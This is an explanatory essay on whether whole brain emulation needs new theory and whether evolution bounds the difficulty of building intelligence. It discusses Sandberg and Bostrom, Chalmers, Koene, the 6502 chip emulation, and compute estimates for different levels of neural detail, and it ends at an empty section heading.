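# Whole brain emulation without new theory, and evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of intelligence

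## Two arguments from the existence of brains

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of building an intelligent machine by copying a brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and run a computer model that reproduces its internal workings, and so its behaviour. Supporters argue that this requires better microscopes and bigger computers but no theory of how thought works. A separate argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so producing it cannot be harder than what natural selection did, and human engineers, who can plan, ought to be able to do it too.

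Forecasters of artificial intelligence have used both arguments for decades. The two have different weak points, and finding them requires a little neuroscience and arithmetic about computers.

### Neurons, spikes and wiring maps

Brains do most of their fast signalling with nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. These signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along a thin fibre to its synapses with other cells. Synapses differ in strength, and many strengthen or weaken with use, which is a large part of how animals learn.

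A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that the largest connectome so far by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many, a difference of between five and six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

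A connectome is a static map of a brain whose activity changes from one millisecond to the next. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that connectivity alone does not reveal how often neurons fire, in what pattern, or how their synapses behave. Electron microscopes also capture little of the molecular detail on which those properties depend. Even so, after the male fly map came out in September 2026, people posted videos of the fly's brain apparently playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos and concluded that flies have not been uploaded. He found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

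### Emulation, simulation and the price of detail

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator that lets a laptop run games written for an old console reproduces the contents of the console's memory and what the processor does to them, but not the electrical behaviour of the circuits. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that set the terms for most later discussion, applied the idea to brains. It defines a simulation as reproducing only some properties of a system, such as its outward behaviour. An emulation reproduces the system's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and therefore behaves like the original.

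Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

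By this standard, realistic behaviour is not enough to make a model an emulation. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced a complete fruit fly brain emulation connected to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Whether Eon's model qualifies depends on how much of the fly's inner workings it reproduces.

A model's level of detail is the smallest biological part it represents, which can range from a whole brain region to a single molecule. The right level for the games console is obvious because engineers designed the chip so that its logic would not depend on individual electrons. Nobody designed the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom had to assume that a similarly convenient level exists for it. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which details are necessary as central and unresolved.

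More detailed neuron models need more computation. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer (strictly, a floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second, which older papers write as FLOPS. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), which uses the older notation, gives rough estimates for modelling one neuron in real time. An extremely simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents of ions through the cell membrane, needs 1.2 million FLOP/s. A model that also divides the cell into many compartments needs another three or four orders of magnitude more.

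Multiplied by 86 billion neurons, these figures come to about 10^14 FLOP/s with the simplest model, 10^17 with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and 10^20 to 10^21 with compartments. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley version for a year would use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The assumed level of detail alone changes the compute required by six or seven orders of magnitude.

### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote both arguments out as premises and a conclusion. They appear here almost in his words.

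| | Emulation argument | Evolutionary argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The human brain is a machine. | Evolution produced human-level intelligence. |
| Premise 2 | Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine. | If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long. |
| Premise 3 | If we emulate this machine, there will be AI. | |
| Conclusion | Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. | Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. |

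Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, a much more cautious timescale than that of most people who cite him. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.

Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine because every other organ seems to be one, in the sense of a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Several well-known critics of AI do not deny this. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that no ordinary algorithm could reproduce human thought, but he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes, and Chalmers replies that an artificial system might exploit the same processes. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that an emulation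 might behave intelligently and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. The remaining objection is that something non-physical steers the brain and cannot be reproduced. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The premise that an emulated brain would be AI is close to true by definition. Chalmers counts a model as an emulation only if it captures internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour, and he defines human-level intelligence as human patterns of behaviour. So the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that we will be able to emulate a brain.

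Chalmers supports that claim in two ways. First, he argues that a machine is nothing over and above microscopic physical processes, which a computer can simulate as closely as one likes. Second, biologists keep getting better at understanding and modelling biological machines, and he sees no sign of a limit. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because it would justify only a simulation of every particle in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that even if a computer could in theory compute what a brain does, the computation may not be feasible. For emulation to arrive before long, a less detailed simulation would have to work. The trend in biology is some evidence that one would, but Chalmers himself had the impression that most neuroscientists found the popular timetables for brain emulation overoptimistic.

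In the evolutionary argument, Chalmers reasons that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without any intelligence to guide it, then people, who can plan, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. He notes that one could resist this by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, relied on non-mechanical processes, or needed either an enormous amount of luck or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate.

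For clarity, he suggests inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "produced human-level intelligence" in both premises. This makes the step from evolution to engineering more plausible, but it makes the claim about evolution harder to establish. Almost no biologist would dispute that evolution produced human intelligence, yet the history of a single planet does not obviously show that it did so without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom built two more explicit versions of the argument largely to examine this point.

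Neither argument identifies the method by which AI will first arrive, as Chalmers notes.

### Flight, and what an upper bound is

The evolutionary argument is older than Chalmers's wording. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued that vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) had evolved large brains and imaging eyes independently, and that birds had reached abilities like those of the higher mammals with different brain structures. He thought that if so many lines of descent had arrived at intelligence, engineers could be confident of getting there "in short order". He compared this to aviation, where birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before humans managed it, and humans then outdid the animals within a few decades.

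Moravec also used the comparison with flight to argue that AI was failing for lack of computing power. Early aircraft failed because their engines were too heavy for the power they produced, and he wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He estimated that the computers of 1976 had about a millionth of the computing power of the human visual system.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a set of notes from the same month, preserved among the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The notes share Moravec's general optimism but express doubt that the ideas then current in AI would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. They also include the remark that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution can only modify what already lives and reproduces, so there may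 be easier designs open to engineers that evolution could never have reached.

The remark also helps to show that evolution's success sets an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. Suppose we measure a problem's difficulty by the resources needed by the most efficient method that reliably solves it. Any known reliable method then sets an upper bound, because the most efficient method needs no more resources than the known one. It may need far fewer or nearly as many, and the known method doesn't show which. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about evolution, whose success shows that there is one way to produce intelligence but not whether it is the only way or the easiest.

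Evolution turned out to be a very loose upper bound on the difficulty of flight, because engineers designed aircraft without repeating anything like evolution's search. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imagined sceptic who objects that engineers might have to breed flying machines, since evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to make a bird. Intelligence may not go the same way as flight, but the example shows that the length of evolution's search need not imply much about the length of ours.

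### Running, searching and copying

The question "How hard is it to build a brain?" combines three kinds of difficulty, which a door key can illustrate. The first is the difficulty of running the thing, and turning a key in its lock takes almost no effort. The second is the difficulty of finding it by search. If the lock has five pins, each of which can sit at any of ten heights, there are 100,000 possible keys and only one opens the door. Someone with no key and no understanding of locks could cut blanks until one worked, but should expect to spoil tens of thousands of them. The third is the difficulty of copying it. A locksmith who has the original key can clamp it in a machine and trace its profile onto a blank in a few minutes, without ever having seen the lock.

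Suppose a burglar opens a door after spoiling 40,000 key blanks. He has shown that 40,000 blanks are enough, though a person with a lockpick might have needed only a minute. If he had succeeded on the tenth blank, ten would be a misleading estimate of what his method requires, because anyone who repeats it should still expect to spoil tens of thousands. A single success therefore gives a trustworthy upper bound only if it was not a fluke.

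A copy works only if it reproduces the details that matter. A locksmith's machine must get each cut in a key right to a fraction of a millimetre, but it can ignore the maker's name on the head. If the same machine copies a modern car key, the copy may fit the lock but not start the engine, because the machine copies the metal and not the chip inside.

Whole brain emulation skips the search for a design, but it requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. The evolutionary argument is about the search. Moravec's remarks on computing power were about the computation needed to run an intelligent program, which is why his critic could grant him a billionfold increase and still ask where the right program would come from. The computation needed for running and for searching is also linked. A search by trial and selection has to test each candidate, and Shulman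 and Bostrom note that testing typically takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm. If testing a candidate means running something like a brain, then the computation for a single brain, which depends on the level of detail assumed, is multiplied over the whole search.

Chalmers's premises therefore depend partly on engineering: imaging a whole brain finely enough, storing the data, and building a computer that can run the model. Once somebody has specified the level of detail, these are problems of scale and money. Specifying that level, and working out how neurons and synapses behave at it, requires science we don't yet have. The evolutionary argument depends on whether human intelligence was a likely outcome or a freak one, which engineering cannot settle. The level of detail affects what a scan must capture and how fast the computer must be in the emulation argument, and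 how much computation is needed to test candidates in the evolutionary argument. It remains to be found out whether any one level makes scanning, modelling and running a brain all practicable, and how much evolution's success can establish about how hard it is to find a design without copying one.

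## What it means to emulate a brain without new theory

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation needs a database and a set of rules. The database holds all the necessary low-level information about one brain, such as the shapes of its neurons and the positions, sizes and types of its synapses. The rules describe how each part changes in response to the parts around it. Emulating a piece of cortex requires knowing its layout and how the tissue responds to signals, but not why it has that layout.

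They give the example of brain rhythms. Large groups of neurons sometimes fire in step, which may help the brain combine features, such as the colour and shape of a ball, into one object. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will reproduce it, even if nobody understands what it does.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define emulation mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. The system follows two equations:

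x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, a simulation only has to produce nearly the same outputs, while an emulation must also have the same f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. For a whole brain f would be unmanageably large, so the proposal relies on breaking it into one small rule per part:

x_i(t+1) = f_k(inputs to i, x_i(t), θ_i)

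Here x_i is the state of part i, which might be a single neuron. All parts of type k share the rule f_k, called a component model, and θ_i stands for part i's own parameter values, such as the voltage at which it fires. The wiring map specifies where each part's inputs come from.

A brain emulation probably can't meet the strict definition. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until two copies behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation of a person that met this standard would do something the person might have done, though not necessarily what the person would have done.

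Bostrom restated the claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that researchers could emulate a brain without discovering how human cognition works, as long as they understood how the brain's basic elements function, and that the remaining obstacles are technological.

### Six assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind their claim. One is physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, which they consider convenient but not necessary if the aim is to reproduce human behaviour. Six other assumptions matter more, and each could be false.

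Computability means that an ordinary digital computer could in principle calculate what a brain does, or at least that anything it could not calculate makes no difference to behaviour. A clear example of a human ability that no algorithm can match would refute this. Repeated failures to emulate brains, with no other good explanation, would be weaker evidence against it. Although brains work with continuous quantities and computers with discrete ones, a computer only has to be more precise than the brain's own noise. Sixteen bits divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while the background noise in recordings from brain tissue is on the order of tens of microvolts. Quantum effects of the kind Penrose proposes would be a bigger complication, but Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that the relevant quantum states would last at most 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders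 of magnitude too short to affect neural activity.

Non-organicism is the assumption that understanding the brain's parts and their interactions is enough to emulate it, without a total understanding of the brain. To refute it, someone would have to build a model from parts that each passed every test in isolation, connect them correctly, and find that the whole still did not behave like a brain. Such a failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might just be missing an interaction. That interaction could involve signalling chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells, electric currents that leak from one neuron to its neighbours, or processing that glia (brain cells that are not neurons) may do. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that an emulation would need the chemicals, and possible that it would need the currents and the glia.

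Scale separation holds if one can predict larger, slower processes without tracking each smaller, faster one. It would make a convenient level of detail possible, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible without it. Researchers could test for it by modelling the same piece of tissue at two levels of detail and checking whether the finer model behaves differently in any way that matters.

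Component tractability means that researchers can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to model them accurately. This assumption would be in doubt if models of single neurons kept failing on new inputs, however much data went into them. Modellers have software that adjusts the ion channels in a model neuron until it responds to injected current as the real cell did. They have found that different combinations of channels can produce the same activity, but the combinations that work lie in narrow, separate regions, so a plausible guess at the values is unlikely to be good enough. The brain's chemistry adds more unknowns. In 2008 neuroscientists knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, substances that adjust how neurons respond, and they were still finding more.

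Simulation tractability requires that an emulation could run on a computer somebody could build. This condition would fail if the emulation had to track every molecule, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take 10^43 FLOP/s.

Scale separation, component tractability and simulation tractability must all hold at the same level of detail. Physicists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but a brain model made of them would take too much computation to run. A model made of whole brain regions would take little computation, but writing down the rule for a region might require the theory of cognition that emulation was supposed to avoid.

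Brain-centredness is the assumption that the model needs to include only the brain and some parts of the body. It would be false if accurate behaviour required a detailed model of the entire body. The spinal cord poses a mild version of this problem, because it seems to learn and partly controls standing and walking. It has only about 13.5 million neurons, so including it would add very little work. If engineers instead attached a scanned brain to a generic spinal cord, the emulated person might need months to regain control of the simulated body, like a patient recovering from a spinal injury.

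### Degrees of success

Sandberg and Bostrom treat emulation as a matter of degree, with a series of success criteria that starts with collections of data and ends with questions of personal identity.

| Level | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at a particular size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
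| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for every low-level object in the brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
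| 6a | Social-role emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, for example by doing all the tasks of a normal human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

The parts list, the scan and the database are milestones on the way to an emulation. At the other end of the scale, Sandberg and Bostrom largely leave aside consciousness and personal identity, because there is no agreed way to test for them.

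For forecasts of AI, the species-generic level is enough, because a generic human emulation would meet Chalmers's standard even if it had no particular person's memories. Individual emulation requires much more accurate data. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points out that tracing methods can miss synapses. Neuroscientists think memories are stored in synaptic connections, so these omissions could erase or distort what an emulated person remembers, much as amnesia does. Sandberg and Bostrom propose training an animal before scanning it and then checking whether the emulation still has the trained response, which could reveal such damage.

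Zanichelli and colleagues list the continued lack of standard tests for brain emulations among the main obstacles to measuring progress. They want tests to check how a model behaves in a body and responds to deliberate disturbances, as well as whether it predicts neural activity. They also propose calling a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the original brain's neurons.

### Three meanings of "theory"

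Whether emulation needs new theory depends on what counts as theory. The word could mean a theory of cognition, which would explain how memory, language or reasoning arises from the activity of neurons. It could also mean component models, which are the rules f_k in the equation above, or translation rules, which turn what a microscope shows into the parameter values θ_i. Linssen and Koene divide modellers' work in a similar way. Modellers choose which features of the brain to represent, establish how those features change over time, and then derive the parameter values from measurements or infer them some other way.

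The claim is only that emulation doesn't need a theory of cognition. To run an emulation from a list of neurons and connections, researchers still need models of the components and values for the models' parameters. Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need models to recognise which data are relevant. Researchers also need some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test the result. For instance, nobody could check whether an emulation enters deep sleep without knowing what brain activity in deep sleep looks like.

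Synapses show why translation rules are difficult. In an electron microscope image, a synapse appears as two membranes close together, with small bubbles of neurotransmitter on one side and a dark thickening on the other. Most synapses in the cortex have a prominent thickening and mainly excite the receiving neuron, while a minority have a thin one and appear to inhibit it. The thickness therefore gives an imperfect but useful translation rule for whether a synapse excites or inhibits.

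The strength of a synapse is harder to determine. Many synapses are "silent" because the receiving side lacks a type of receptor it needs to respond normally, though stimulation can make them active. Silent and active synapses seem to look the same in electron microscope images, so a modeller working from those images alone would give the silent ones a strength they don't have. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an emulation project may also have to detect whether the receptor is present, and suggest an imaging method that labels particular proteins.

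A neuron's shape is also an uncertain guide to how it fires. For one well-studied class of cortical neurons, some studies have found a link between shape and firing pattern and others have not. In their chapter on interpreting scans, Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue".

### A microprocessor copied from photographs

Engineers have already copied one information-processing machine in roughly the way that emulation requires. That machine is the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. The 6502's original paper designs are long gone, according to the blog post *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman stripped the casing from some old chips with sulphuric acid and photographed the circuits through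 a microscope.

In *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, James, Silverman and Silverman describe how they traced the shapes in each layer of the chip as polygons and converted the polygons into a list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. Each transistor is a tiny switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. They ran the list through a simple transistor-circuit simulator, and the model worked correctly as soon as they had finished tracing.

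Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the copy of the chip to test the methods of neuroscience. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal whose brain was the chip. They could read the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, and stores the result.

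In one analysis, Jonas and Kording used only the chip's wiring. An algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections, as similar algorithms sort neurons. Some of the types made sense, such as one containing the transistors that hold the chip's stored state. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groupings left Jonas and Kording far from explaining how it works.

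They then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor," because these transistors only help to perform simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need. They also analyzed the activity of single transistors and the correlations between them. The analyses revealed interesting structure but not how the chip processes information.

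The experiment supports the central idea of emulation. The simulator contains a list of parts, their connections and a rule for how a transistor behaves. It contains no description of an adder or of Donkey Kong, yet the games run. Jonas and Kording say that the wiring map was the crucial first step towards the simulation. Their failed analyses also show that having a perfect working copy of a machine doesn't automatically explain how it works.

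But engineers already understood the chip's transistors. The component model came from electronics, and the translation rule was easy because engineers know which overlapping shapes in a photograph make a transistor. Neurons are far more complicated than transistors and partly random, and a human brain has hundreds of types of them. The 6502 therefore shows that a machine can be emulated without a theory of how the whole machine works, given good component models and translation rules, but it does not show that anyone can obtain those for a brain.

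If James and his colleagues had taken the same photographs without ever having heard of transistors, they would have known which of the 3,510 devices connected to which, but they could not have simulated the chip. They would next have had to put probes on a working chip, vary the voltages going into one device and record what came out. Because the transistors all work in the same way, one thorough set of measurements would have given them much of what they needed. Measuring one neuron would not do the same for a brain, because neurons differ from one another. Sandberg and Bostrom report that there may be as many as 10,000 types of neuron, and they expect that in larger brains every neuron will have to be treated as unique.

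Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that the chip also has well-defined modules, such as its memory registers, and that nobody knows whether the brain has anything similar. This is a serious problem for explaining the brain, but it matters less for emulation, which can leave any modules unidentified if the models of the individual parts are good enough.

### Koene's objection

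The best-known objection to Sandberg and Bostrom's plan from a supporter of emulation concerns this kind of measurement. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the workshop behind their report. He told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that those involved mostly agreed the report was not really a roadmap, because it did not lay out a concrete plan. He said it dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, which means finding a system's equations and parameter values from measurements of its structure and activity.

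Asked about the six assumptions, Koene broadly accepted five of them. He found it odd to list brain-centredness as an assumption at all, since how much of the body to include is a choice. He is not sceptical about emulation itself, but he objects that you cannot learn what a brain's parts do from pictures of it.

His alternative is to draw an imaginary box around a small piece of tissue, decide which signals going in and out of it matter, record them, and find a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. He cites the work of the neural engineer Ted Berger on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Berger used a type of equation called a Volterra expansion. For a single input u and output y, it looks like this:

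y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) u(t−a) + Σ k₂(a,b) u(t−a) u(t−b) + …

The numbers k₁ give the effect of each past input on its own, and the numbers k₂ give the extra effect of each pair of past inputs. Further terms cover groups of three or more. The equation does not refer to ion channels or the function of the hippocampus, so this too is a way of copying without a theory of cognition.

The method needs a great deal of data. If the output depends on the last 100 time steps, there are 100 values of k₁ to find, 5,050 values of k₂, and over 170,000 values for groups of three time steps. These counts are for a single input, and a typical neuron has thousands. Linssen and Koene warn that fitting time rises steeply with the number of interacting variables.

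Scanning at the resolution of synapses makes the problem worse because it destroys the brain, so engineers cannot later stimulate a neuron whose parameters are unclear from the images. Recording the brain's activity beforehand would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. Researchers would also have to switch particular neurons on or off and observe the effects.

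Koene's criticism is not entirely fair. Sandberg and Bostrom do discuss how to estimate parameters, and one of their milestones is to show that researchers can deduce all the relevant functional properties from scans. They also outline an experiment in which researchers would image a piece of nervous system whose function they already know and see whether they could recover that function from the images. If the images were not enough, other types of scan would have to supply the missing information.

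A stronger reply is that researchers don't need to perform system identification on the brain they want to copy. They could stimulate and record a large sample of neurons, scan those same neurons, and learn how a neuron's appearance relates to its behaviour. They could then apply that relationship to a scan of a brain whose activity nobody had recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning the relationship in small animals, where recording nearly every neuron is feasible, and then using it on mammals, where such recording probably won't be feasible for the foreseeable future. Koene himself mentions the possibility of using libraries of correlations between structure and function.

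This reply keeps the plan logically sound, but it relies on two assumptions that nobody has yet shown to be true. The preserved tissue must contain enough information to determine the parameters, and a relationship learned from one set of neurons must hold for others, perhaps in a different species. Silent synapses show that ordinary electron microscopy misses at least one important property, though protein labels might reveal it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved challenge.

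Sandberg and Bostrom's closing assessment therefore looks too optimistic. They call for a "research push" on inferring the properties of neurons and synapses, and expect "relatively business-as-usual development" of models and computers. Bostrom may still be right that no conceptual breakthrough is necessary, since patient measurement could be enough to learn how a synapse's appearance relates to its strength. But nobody can budget for that work as they would for a faster microscope, because nobody knows whether appearance predicts strength reliably enough.

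The amount of measurement needed also depends on which signals researchers choose to reproduce. Koene suspects that the timing of spikes will often be enough, with much finer measurements needed in some places, but he stressed that this was only a hunch.

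## How much biological detail an emulation needs

Koene's hunch about spike timing is a guess about scale separation. If he is right, a modeller who captures the timing of spikes can predict what a brain will do without tracking every ion and protein that helped produce them. It is not obvious that brains can be modelled this way. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. If one neuron can change a decision, perhaps one synapse can change whether that neuron fires, and a few molecules can affect the synapse enough to do the same.

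### Lasers, computers and turbulence

In some systems, such chains of influence make no practical difference. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, which contains an enormous number of atoms interacting with an oscillating electromagnetic field. The light can oscillate only in a limited number of patterns, called modes, and a physicist can accurately simulate how the modes grow and decay without tracking individual atoms.

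Computer logic is their other example. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, but a circuit responds the same way to any voltage well above its threshold and passes on a clean signal. Small errors therefore die out from one circuit to the next, so an emulator can work with ones and zeros.

Turbulence is the opposite case, because swirls of many sizes affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom say that predicting the large-scale motion is impossible without simulating all of the small-scale motion. If brains worked like this, emulation would fail, because events too small for the model to represent would keep changing the larger ones and the model could not reproduce the brain's internal causal workings. Biologists might still learn something from the model about particular phenomena.

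Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels of detail below which an emulation might not need to model the brain. A simple rule for how a synapse's strength changes might replace the chemistry inside it, or the concentrations of molecules might replace the molecules themselves. They think it less likely that small columns of cortical neurons could replace single neurons. They also list the atom as a likely cut-off, though modeling every atom would take a huge amount of computing power. Scale separation therefore probably holds at some level, but emulation requires it to hold at a level that is feasible to model.

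### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the levels in their estimates from a list that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop that led to their report. From level 4 onwards, each level adds something to the previous one. The memory and computing figures are for emulating a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOP/s) |
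|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI programs | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | About 100,000 regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population model | The average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The spikes of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
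| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | The forms taken by groups of joined proteins | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | The location of those groups within the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
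| 10. Single molecules | The position and random motion of each molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate |

These figures are rough, and at least one seems to contain an error. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the figure for level 4 does not fit the method used elsewhere in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 time steps per second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s.

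In an informal poll, workshop participants generally agreed that emulation would require a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are probably not a representative sample. Even if the consensus was right, it left the computing requirement uncertain by a factor of ten million, the difference between the figures for levels 4 and 6.

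How much this uncertainty matters depends on the timescale. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that each extra order of magnitude of computing would delay emulation by about five years if computers kept improving at their usual rate. If the trend in supercomputers continued, a $1 million machine could run a level 4 emulation in 2019 and a level 6 emulation in 2044. With the slower trend in ordinary computers, the dates were 2042 and 2087. A delay of 25 to 45 years is small on Chalmers's timescale of centuries, but it would make a forecast for the next decade or two wrong. At level 10, the same method gives dates in the twenty-second and twenty-third centuries, too far ahead to expect the trends of 2008 to hold.

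### The trade-off between theory and detail

The table shows a steep trade-off between theory and computing. The data for a level 2 model would take up only about 30 megabytes, but its rules for brain regions involved in language or planning would amount to a theory of cognition.

A model of individual molecules can use basic mechanics, but it needs the type, position and velocity of about 10^25 molecules and has to update them 10^15 times for each second of brain activity. Estimates of the computing required are very uncertain. Carlsmith mentions a 2018 talk in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, about thirteen orders of magnitude less than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for single molecules.

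Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and reach only a few microseconds even on high-performance machines. Important events such as the opening of an ion channel often take milliseconds or longer, so these simulations are too short to capture them. The researchers consider it unrealistic to emulate even a single neuron this way, and expect such simulations to contribute indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

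Between these extremes, anyone who leaves out a detail is claiming that the emulation can work without it. For example, an integrate-and-fire neuron has no ion channels and simply adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold. A modeller who builds an emulation from such neurons is claiming that the threshold rule captures everything the channels do that matters to the emulation. This is a modest theory compared with an explanation of language, but it is still a theory and may be false. The claim that emulation needs no new theory is therefore most plausible at the levels of detail that require the most computation.

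The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich has shown how theory can reduce the need for computation. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich analysed how they produce different firing patterns and used this analysis to derive a model with only two variables, one for the neuron's voltage and one for its recovery after a spike. His model takes 13 operations per millisecond, about 90 times fewer. In his own comparison, it had 21 of the biological features he looked for, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model had 19.

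This saving required a mathematical understanding of what the ion channels were doing. Sandberg and Bostrom say that similar reductions might work for parts of a neuron, but that each would require the same kind of understanding. The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Izhikevich's model can behave differently depending on the length of the time step, and that running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

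Researchers could also discover what to leave out by trial and error. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until its behaviour changes noticeably. Researchers would not have to understand in advance why a detail was unnecessary. The first emulations might be more detailed than later ones, because their builders would not yet know which parts they could safely drop. But the method requires an accurate detailed model to start with, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues recommend beginning with worms, fish larvae and flies.

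### What 86 billion neurons cost to run

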